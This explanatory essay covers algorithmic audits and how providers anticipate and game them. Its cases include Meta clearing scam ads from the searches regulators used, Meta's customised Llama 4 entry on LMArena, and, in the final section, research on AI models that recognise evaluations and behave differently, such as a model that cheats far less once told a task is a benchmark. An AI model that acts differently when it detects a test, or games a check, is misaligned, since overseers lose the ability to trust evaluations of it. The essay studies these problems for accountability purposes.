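# Algorithmic audits and the providers who can see them coming

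## What an algorithmic audit is and why providers can see it coming

An algorithmic audit is an independent assessment of an automated system, or of the company that runs it, against stated criteria. The system might score job applicants, order the posts in a social media feed or, like a general-purpose AI model, answer questions. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. Its definition also requires an audit to serve accountability, so that somebody can compare the system with an expectation and act on the result. This excludes papers that study fairness in the abstract without that aim.

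In an algorithmic audit, the provider is whoever builds or runs the system. The auditor sends it inputs, reads documents or interviews staff to learn how the system treats its users, the people who encounter it in ordinary life. But the auditor observes how the system treats the auditor, which may be different. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, by Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, describes this as a game in which the platform can run one model for its users and answer the auditor with another. An audit is credible to the extent that something prevents this substitution or makes it risky.

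### Who audits, and at whose invitation

In an internal audit, the provider examines itself, using its own staff or contractors who lack strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cites as an example SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from the US Federal Reserve that requires banks to evaluate their own models. Insiders know the system best, but the provider decides what to do with their findings. For example, around 2017, one part of Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower, as Cen and Alur recount in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

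A commissioned outside audit is done by an independent firm under contract. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, relies on such audits. It lets an employer use automated hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

Public authorities can also inspect companies. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms, the European Commission can order an inspection and the company must submit to it.

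Finally, researchers, journalists and campaign groups audit systems without asking permission. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* describes one such audit, of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence. The auditors could not get the database they wanted, so they used a public record of homicide victims, and a civil society organisation put them in touch with women who had suffered such violence.

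Researchers use the terms for auditors inconsistently. Cen and Alur call an auditor the company hires "external", while Birhane and colleagues call the same auditor "internal" because it has a contract with the company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third party" for organisations with no such contract. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, uses the term more broadly for any assessment by someone outside the provider. Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), also from CDT, offers a more useful test than the label by asking who controls which systems the inquiry covers, what questions the auditor may ask, and whether the findings are made public.

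### What an audit is supposed to achieve

A main reason to audit is to check claims that outsiders cannot check themselves. Cen and Alur compare auditing with the car industry, where manufacturers state a model's fuel economy and the US Environmental Protection Agency audits the figure. The need is greater for the largest AI models, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that independent experts see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

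Audits also inform the public. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites an outside audit of commercial facial-analysis systems that exposed large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

The third purpose is deterrence. A provider that expects scrutiny may fix a problem before any auditor arrives, and Brundage and colleagues argue that the prospect of review encourages investment in safeguards. But Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of audits led to the accountability their authors wanted. Raji, Honigsberg and Xu compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to deliver accountability. An audit can also meet its formal standard but miss the standard's purpose, a failure that *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines in software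 for analysing DNA evidence.

Deterrence depends on how the provider responds to the threat. Research on strategic classification, which studies how people adjust their behaviour to an algorithm's rules, distinguishes genuine improvement from gaming. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adopts this distinction, which also applies to companies under audit. A strategic provider passes the audit in whatever way costs least, whether that means repairing the system or only making it look good on the day.

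### Why the provider usually knows

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators tend to declare their audits and that providers can often detect the undeclared ones. Most of the things that reveal an auditor exist for reasons that are easy to defend.

Regulators that use legal powers to inspect a company also have to give it legal notice. When the Commission orders an inspection under the Digital Markets Act, its decision must state the subject and purpose, the starting date, the possible fines and the company's right to have the decision reviewed (the clause is reproduced in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of the Act). This is ordinary due process, since a company that faces a fine should be able to contest the order and hold the inspectors to its terms. Even if the inspectors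 arrive unannounced, the company then knows what they have come to look at.

Access creates a second signal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues list three ways in which platforms identify auditors:

- the auditor uses a special research interface, known as an API;
- the auditor's internet address is on a list of exemptions from the platform's blocks on automated data collection;
- the auditor's questions form a pattern that ordinary traffic does not.

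Platforms have good reasons to control who collects data in bulk, since they hold users' private information and trade secrets. The law often supports them. California's privacy act does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets under its rules on risk assessments, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires auditors to respect confidentiality. But a provider that can identify an auditor can also tailor its response. According to Reuters, Meta did this when it removed the scam advertisements that Japanese regulators would have found in their searches.

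A provider may also know in advance what an audit will measure. New York's rules name the figures that a bias audit must contain, including selection rates and impact ratios (a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group). Without common measures, nobody could compare two products, or the same product from one year to the next, and a company could fairly complain that it did not know the standard. But a company that knows the measures can optimize its product for them. Brundage and colleagues want standard criteria that are also hard to game, and note that no universally accepted set yet exists for the most advanced AI systems.

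Audit schedules are just as public. New York requires a new audit every year. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits every year and publish transparency reports every six months. Fixed dates let auditors plan their work and make one year's report comparable with the next. For matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance, an annual or semiannual review may well be enough.

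*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates how a provider can exploit a known audit schedule. The provider reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds, and the auditor checks some of them. A provider that knows the schedule reports honestly in the audited rounds and overstates the figure by 0.05 in all the others, so the auditor finds no discrepancy. Choosing the rounds at random makes the schedule irregular but not secret, and the auditor still finds nothing if the provider learns which rounds were chosen. The provider loses its perfect record only when the auditor keeps the selection private. The data are synthetic, so the result demonstrates a mechanism but does not show how many companies exploit it.

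Providers of the largest AI models often help to write the terms of their audits. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments usually rest on individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also explain the companies' concerns that deep access could leak designs or show attackers how to get round safeguards, and that supervising evaluators takes up staff time. Some negotiation is unavoidable, since an auditor cannot examine everything, but through it the provider learns where the auditor will look and can often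 influence the choice.

Uninvited audits avoid most of these signals but reveal less, because an auditor generally can't see deep inside a system without alerting its provider. Eticas Foundation notes that uninvited auditors can start only once a system's effects are visible in the world, and that because they have so little inside information, they do not aim for a conclusive verdict on the whole system.

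### What the auditor can see, and a measure of unequal treatment

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given input). Grey-box access is between the two and might include, for instance, the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. Cen and Alur liken black-box access to crash-testing a car; with the weights, the auditor can also inspect every component.

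They recommend black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it protects trade secrets and works the same way for every kind of model. They also argue that its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, unlike those from a test of human recruiters, who could misreport their preferences. That holds only if the provider passes on the model's real answers. Godinot and colleagues instead assume that the provider controls the channel and can alter an answer before it reaches the auditor, without changing the model.

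A common fairness measure shows what is at stake. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap = (share of group A with a favourable decision) − (share of group B with a favourable decision)

The auditor estimates the gap in recommendation rates between groups on an audit set, the inputs used to test the system. Suppose the audit set for a hiring tool holds 100 men and 100 women, and the tool recommends 60 of the men and 45 of the women for interview. The gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. If the auditor tolerates a gap of up to 0.05, the tool fails. But if the provider changes ten of the women's rejections to recommendations during the audit only, the women's rate rises to 0.55 and the tool passes. Real applicants still face a gap of 0.15, and an auditor who has only the 200 answers has no direct way to tell.

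### When the threat of an audit deters

Whether a provider would do any of this depends on what it stands to gain. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, introduced the standard way to analyse that decision. He assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. For an offender who cares only about the average monetary outcome, the expected value of an offence is the income from it minus the probability of conviction times the punishment.

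For an audit, the chance of conviction has two parts. Let p be the chance that an audit takes place in a given year, d the chance that the audit exposes the conduct, F the penalty, and g what the provider gains in that year by not complying. The provider complies if

p × d × F > g

Suppose g = 10, F = 50 and d = 0.8. Each audit then costs a non-compliant provider 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average, so compliance pays once p exceeds 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Slightly more than one audit every four years is enough if the provider cannot tell when it is being audited.

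If the provider recognises nine audits in ten and behaves well during them, only the tenth can expose anything, so d falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. An audit now costs the provider 4 on average, and the required p is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no audit frequency is high enough. Even with an audit every year, the provider keeps an expected profit of 6.

The regulator could audit several times a year, but the audits' chances of exposing the conduct are seldom independent. A provider that recognises the auditor's account in March will recognise it again in June. If the chances were independent and each audit had a 0.08 chance of success, the chance that at least one of three audits succeeded would be 1 − 0.92³, or about 0.22. That would be enough to deter the provider, since with these figures anything above 0.2 deters.

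*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also emphasizes detection, using a slightly different model. Its auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a defect in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given defect is 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three yearly audits. If the probability of spotting a defect were 0.08 instead of 0.8, the three-year chance would be only 0.09.

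Higher penalties are the other obvious remedy. With d at 0.08, F would have to exceed 125 if audits came every year, and 500, ten times the original figure, if they came every fourth year. But legislators cap fines, at levels ranging from $1,500 per violation under New York's hiring law to 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act. Detection may also bring other losses, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds to the fine in its version of the condition. Making audits harder to recognise, for example by mixing the questions that count with many that do not, raises d directly. With F at 50 and an audit every year, the threat still deters a provider that can recognise almost three audits in four.

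The condition treats p as fixed, but an auditor who pays for each audit and chooses when to make one will also respond to the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the result, which game theorists call the paradox of penalties. In equilibrium, a larger penalty makes audits less frequent, and the rate of compliance depends only on the auditor's own costs and rewards. In the first example above, doubling F to 100 would let the auditor reduce p to 0.125, where the provider is as tempted as before. Later work has disputed how well the paradox holds when the game repeats or has many players. A law that requires an audit every year avoids the problem because the auditor no longer decides whether to audit, but the provider then knows when to expect one.

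## Meta, the Ad Library searches in Japan and the 2020 election study

In 2024, Japanese regulators looked for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram with a test that Meta, their owner, could watch and repeat. Some of the ads promoted fraudulent investments, and others used AI to fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would probably reduce both fraud and Meta's revenue. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) uses internal documents by staff in departments including finance, legal, public policy and safety to describe the company's response.

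### How Meta passed the test

Regulators in Japan used the Ad Library, a public database that Meta opened in 2018, where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. Meta's staff noticed the searches and called them a "simple test" of the company's work against scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

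Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort. They also noted that a prominent legislator, Fumiaki Kobayashi of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, had praised the improvement, telling a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing.

Japan did not require advertiser verification. Nobody has shown that the clean search results caused this decision, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees the platforms' handling of such ads, declined to comment to Reuters. The ministry also had police figures, cited in its *Summary of hearings on impersonation ads* (2024), showing that investment fraud on social media remained high and that banner and similar ads were the first contact with the victim in about half of cases. It still chose to let the companies improve their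 own measures while it monitored them.

Meta considered the clean-up a success and added it to what staff called a "general global playbook", for use in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff compiled lists of the keywords that regulators in each country might use. They also made each new Ad Library search trigger a second check of the ads it returned, so a regulator's own search could remove some of the evidence. Most of the playbook is about delay. The plan is for Meta to offer voluntary verification a year before it expects regulation, then ask for time to see whether this works.

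### What the searches measured

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library, because the company also removes them from its platforms. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms.

Meta's deletions were real and protected people who would otherwise have seen the deleted ads. Regulators saw the same ads as everyone else, unlike in the two-model deception that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe. Meta improved its actual product but concentrated the improvement where it expected regulators to look.

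That concentration undermines the second part of Stone's argument. Before the clean-up, the searches gave a rough sample of the scam ads on the platforms. They missed ads that used other words, but they would probably have shown a large rise or fall in scam advertising. Once Meta began deleting whatever the same searches found, the results mainly measured how thorough the deletion was.

Suppose that 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulator's searches can find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the total falls by 5%, but the searches find nothing. If it instead deletes 500 scam ads at random, the total also falls by 5%, but the regulator still finds about 475. The regulator therefore can't tell from a result of zero whether 9,500 scam ads remain or none.

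Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. This is broader evidence than a list of keywords, but reports may also fall because users learn that they achieve nothing and stop making them. Horwitz (2025), who covered the documents for Reuters, found that in 2023 Meta's safety staff thought the company was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

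Police records are harder for Meta to influence. The Japanese ministry's *Monitoring guideline on the distribution of digital advertising*, adopted in September 2025, notes that cases of investment fraud on social media and the resulting losses remained high after the government's 2024 measures. These figures cover all platforms and include frauds that did not begin with an ad, so they can't show how many scam ads Meta was running. But they don't indicate that the wider problem had shrunk as the search results had.

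### Compulsory verification in Taiwan

Taiwan also began with a limited approach, passing a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. When Meta asked for more time, regulators agreed. They were dissatisfied with the results, and in 2024 they required large platforms to verify all advertisers. According to Meta's staff, the regulators said they would fine the company $180,000 for each unverified scam ad.

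The staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper. Meta hurried to comply before the deadlines. It estimated that ads that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products had been bringing in about $342 million a year in Taiwan, or 18% of its advertising business there. Fines of $180,000 each on 1,900 ads would have equaled that revenue.

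Elsewhere, Meta had a financial reason not to act. Horwitz found that the company expected penalties for scam ads of up to $1 billion, while the ads it considered legally riskiest earned it $3.5 billion every six months. The gain g in the deterrence condition was therefore larger than the expected penalty. Stone said that the documents gave a selective view and denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

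Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter rules had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. In Meta's own tests, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29% in the places that required verification. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the ministry counted particular kinds of scam over about a year. During that time, Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, so it is unclear how much of the larger fall came from verification.

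The extra measures may have mattered as much as the size of the fine. In Japan, Meta could do well by clearing the results of a predictable set of searches. In Taiwan, it was liable for any unverified scam ad, and the government had several ways to find one. The threat of a fine was real, since Taiwan fined Meta for four violations in 2025, though the total was only about $590,000.

But part of the improvement came from shifting fraudulent ads to other countries. Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the ads more often in the remaining countries. Staff wrote in March 2025 that this redistributed the revenue and would also redistribute the harm. If a regulator counts only the ads in its own territory, its figures will overstate the worldwide reduction.

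Horwitz ran his own test in November 2025, placing ads that asked users whether they wanted a 10% weekly return on their money. The ads reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta's system did not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, which both required verification.

### Regulatory follow-up in 2026

Japan continued to rely mainly on voluntary measures. In July 2026 the ministry reported on its first round of monitoring in *Summary of monitoring on the distribution of digital advertising* (2026). Meta and four other companies said they checked advertisers' identities according to risk, but did not adequately explain which risks led to which checks. Meta, Google, TikTok and X also gave insufficient information about the ads they had removed. Without it, the ministry could not easily tell whether a company was removing scam ads in general or only those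 that officials were likely to find. Although Meta's ad library was open to manipulation, the same review found that only Meta and Google, of the six companies with their own advertising networks, had a searchable library at all.

The ministry also used its legal powers that month, though not over scam ads specifically. In *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations* (2026), it told Meta and four other companies to correct their annual disclosures about content moderation because the disclosures lacked information the law requires.

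In August, seven ministries and agencies asked Meta and four other platform companies to do more against ads that impersonate celebrities. The Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026) said the damage from such ads was increasing. The authorities asked for stronger identity checks and figures on the number of fraudulent ads removed, according to MLex's *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures* (2026). On 17 November the communications minister said he would keep encouraging voluntary improvement, as the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *Impersonation scam ads* (2026). Social media investment fraud had fallen to 483 cases in September, according to the same site's report on the ministry's hearing of five companies (2026). The fall is encouraging, but we can't tell from a monthly count of all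 such fraud which company's measures helped.

Other governments moved closer to compulsory checks. In August, Singapore ordered Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to verify advertisers against government records (Chee, *New moves tackling social media ads long overdue*, 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission began considering rules that would require advertising platforms to combat fake ads, according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026).

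The most serious step against Meta came on 3 December. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission said that millions of scam ads had generated billions of views in the EU, and that Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor taken effective measures against it. It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. If the Commission confirms these findings, the Act allows it to fine Meta up to 6% of turnover. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said that it had removed 159 million ads in the past year, as ABC News reported in *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The Commission's announcement does not address whether Meta manipulated regulators' searches.

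### The 2020 election study

Meta's platforms also changed during one of the largest academic experiments on social media, though there is much less evidence that the company meant to mislead anyone. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. University academics carried out the research with Meta's researchers (CSMaP, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, 2023).

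The researchers recruited users through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a randomly chosen group a feed that showed the newest posts first. The control group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm selects and orders the posts. One hypothesis was that the chronological feed would reduce political polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

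The experiment found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge over the three months. On Facebook, however, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A reader could conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects its users from misinformation.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) challenged that conclusion. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithmic feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so for part of the study the control group did not have Facebook's ordinary algorithm. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources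 fell by about 24% in a period that began on 3 November and overlapped with the experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The algorithmic feed had 59.1 units of untrustworthy content for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures reduced that figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them, and the difference between the feeds would have been 22% instead of 40.9%. If the measures applied only from 3 November, they covered 51 of the 91 days, and the difference without them would have been about 32%. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin.

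The calculation can't settle the dispute, because the two studies measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with repeated false-news reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news outlets with low ratings for factual reporting. The public also doesn't know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did. An increase in election misinformation after the vote could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

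Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Because they assigned users at random and both groups used Facebook over the same weeks, their comparison is still valid for the feeds as they were then. The problem arises when someone applies the results, including those on attitudes, to the ordinary feed. If the emergency measures made the algorithmic feed unusually clean, the experiment is weaker evidence of how the normal one influences people.

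### Missing users in the Social Science One data

Academics who do not run experiments with Meta often depend on the data it gives them. Social Science One, a research consortium, hosted a large Facebook dataset on how people viewed, clicked and shared links. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that researchers had used the dataset for about two years before learning that it left out roughly half of Facebook's US users. The missing users were those with no detectable political leanings.

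Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, discovered the error when he compared the data with Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content and found that the figures did not match, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). He could do this without access to Facebook's systems because the report was a second source describing the same activity.

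In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data. Fake news made up 7% of clicks, compared with 10% in the faulty version. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to flatter the company. Facebook described the omission as accidental.

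Even the corrected dataset overrepresented fake news, because it included only links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely than other content to pass that threshold. In a separate sample of internet users, fake news made up only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. Researchers knew about the threshold and could adjust for it, but nobody outside Meta could have adjusted for the missing users before Giglietto's discovery. Bagchi and colleagues later used the same dataset to critique the election study, so they too depended on Meta for their evidence.

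### Intent and remedies

Meta's staff in Japan wrote down whom they wanted to keep from finding the ads, which is unusually direct evidence of intent. They may also have wanted to reduce fraud, but that does not make the search results more reliable. The emergency measures of 2020 had an obvious purpose unrelated to the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could conceivably introduce such measures to influence a study's results if it knew about the study, but they do not accuse Meta of doing so.

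A company's intent matters when a regulator decides whether to punish it, but an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion whatever the company intended. Bagchi and colleagues recommend independent research and consistent public disclosure of major changes to algorithms. With a dated record of the emergency measures, Guess and colleagues could have compared the feeds before and after each change. Access to data would also help researchers, but in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was not giving them enough (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

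Such a record would have done little to help the regulators in Japan. Each deletion was an ordinary removal of a scam ad, so a list of them would have looked like good enforcement. To estimate how many scam ads remained, the regulators needed search terms that Meta could not predict, or a random sample of the ads that people in Japan were seeing.

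## Llama 4 and models that recognise tests

Regulators in Japan at least searched the same ads that Facebook's users saw. In April 2025, Meta entered its new language model in a public ranking called LMArena (or Chatbot Arena), but the version it entered was not the one people could download. Journalists, researchers and AI companies rely on LMArena as an outside judgement of which models are best, though it is not an official audit.

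### How LMArena ranks models

Anyone can type a question into LMArena. Two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. LMArena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It allows for the strength of the opponents, so a win over a strong model raises a score more than a win over a weak one. Ignoring ties, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

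P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

A model that is 100 points ahead of another should therefore win about 64% of their contests.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the model on LMArena was not the one Meta had released, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta had customised its entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters.

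The entry had ranked second. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that a user found the released version in 32nd place after LMArena added it. Several rivals, most of them older, ranked higher, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Longer and better formatted answers explain some of the entry's success. When LMArena adjusted scores for length and formatting, the customised version fell from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder. It still ranked far above the released version, so presentation was probably not the only difference.

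LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, did attribute the score to an "experimental chat version", but a reader could easily miss the phrase and assume that the downloadable model had earned 1417. Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open-source version, according to the news report *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

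LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests for others to examine, and from then on scored only the unmodified Maverick. It also promised to update its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

### Private tests and the best of many scores

Meta had also tried many other versions before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million LMArena contests from between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected contests from the site to identify models that companies were testing under other names. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

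A provider could test several variants in this way and publish only the best score. According to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had not officially announced this option and only some providers knew of it. Many of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a provider submits identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and chance gives each copy either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. A single copy averages 1200. With two copies, at least one scores 1210 three times in four, so the better score averages

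0.75 × 1210 + 0.25 × 1190 = 1205

With five copies, the best score averages about 1209. Real errors have no fixed maximum, so the average best score keeps rising as more copies are added. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies averages about 1220.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is within the margin of error, but a provider that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. In a second test, two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

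Private variants usually differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. The paper's simulation includes such differences, but its reported results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. The scores of Meta's 27 variants are not public, so outsiders can't calculate how much selection contributed to the score of 1417.

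Frequent testing also gives a provider more of the questions that LMArena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. They also trained versions of a model with different amounts of arena data. Raising its share of the training mix from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to this kind of test.

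Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test unreleased models privately, but object to publishing the scores selectively. They recommend that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit the number of variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Scoring the chosen variant again on new votes would also remove inflation due to chance. Rescoring would not ensure that the public gets the same variant, and Singh and colleagues point out that LMArena did not guarantee this.

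### Models that recognise a test

Even when an auditor tests exactly the released model, the model can behave differently from how it does in ordinary use. Some car makers wrote software that recognised emissions tests, but a language model can recognise a test without any instruction from its provider. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It is verbalised if the model writes that it may be in a test, in its answer or in the reasoning before it, and unverbalised if it appears only in the model's internal activations.

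A model's ability to recognise a test does not harm an audit if the model behaves the same way regardless. Under Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, Claude may point out that a situation looks like a test, but should act as if the consequences could be real.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes and criticises them. In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI model puts the tested model through simulated situations. Another examines each transcript with tools that translate internal activations into words, and a judge model scores the evidence that the tested model was aware of being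 tested from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

A score of 6 or higher means that the internal evidence links awareness of the test to a concrete choice. The share of tests that Mythos 5.2 recognised could therefore be higher than 43%. The figure also does not measure whether the choices became better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating this. cheema also finds the card unclear about how common awareness was across the audit. Random error is probably not the main problem, since even 400 transcripts would give a margin of only about 5 percentage points. It is harder to check whether the tools translate the activations and the judge model interprets them correctly, which the figure also depends on.

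The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic found internal signs of awareness of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. In 6.5% of turns the awareness was clear but only internal, while in 1.1% the model put it into words. A further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. An auditor who saw only the text would have missed about six in seven of the clear cases.

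Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a simulation lasting many months in which a user became heavily dependent on the model for emotional support. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. Neither the user nor the model mentioned an evaluation, but the translated activations described the conversation as a graded exercise. In about 4,100 audit sessions, Anthropic found that this model verbalised awareness of being tested at a rate similar to earlier models.

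Outside researchers have also found evaluation awareness in other companies' models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. This score is not comparable with Anthropic's figures because it comes from a different test. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost zero to near the level of American models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models, some quite small, and found that all six represented evaluation and ordinary use differently at some internal layers.

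### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick test, which its author calls very tentative, of Claude models on a task where they often cheated. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

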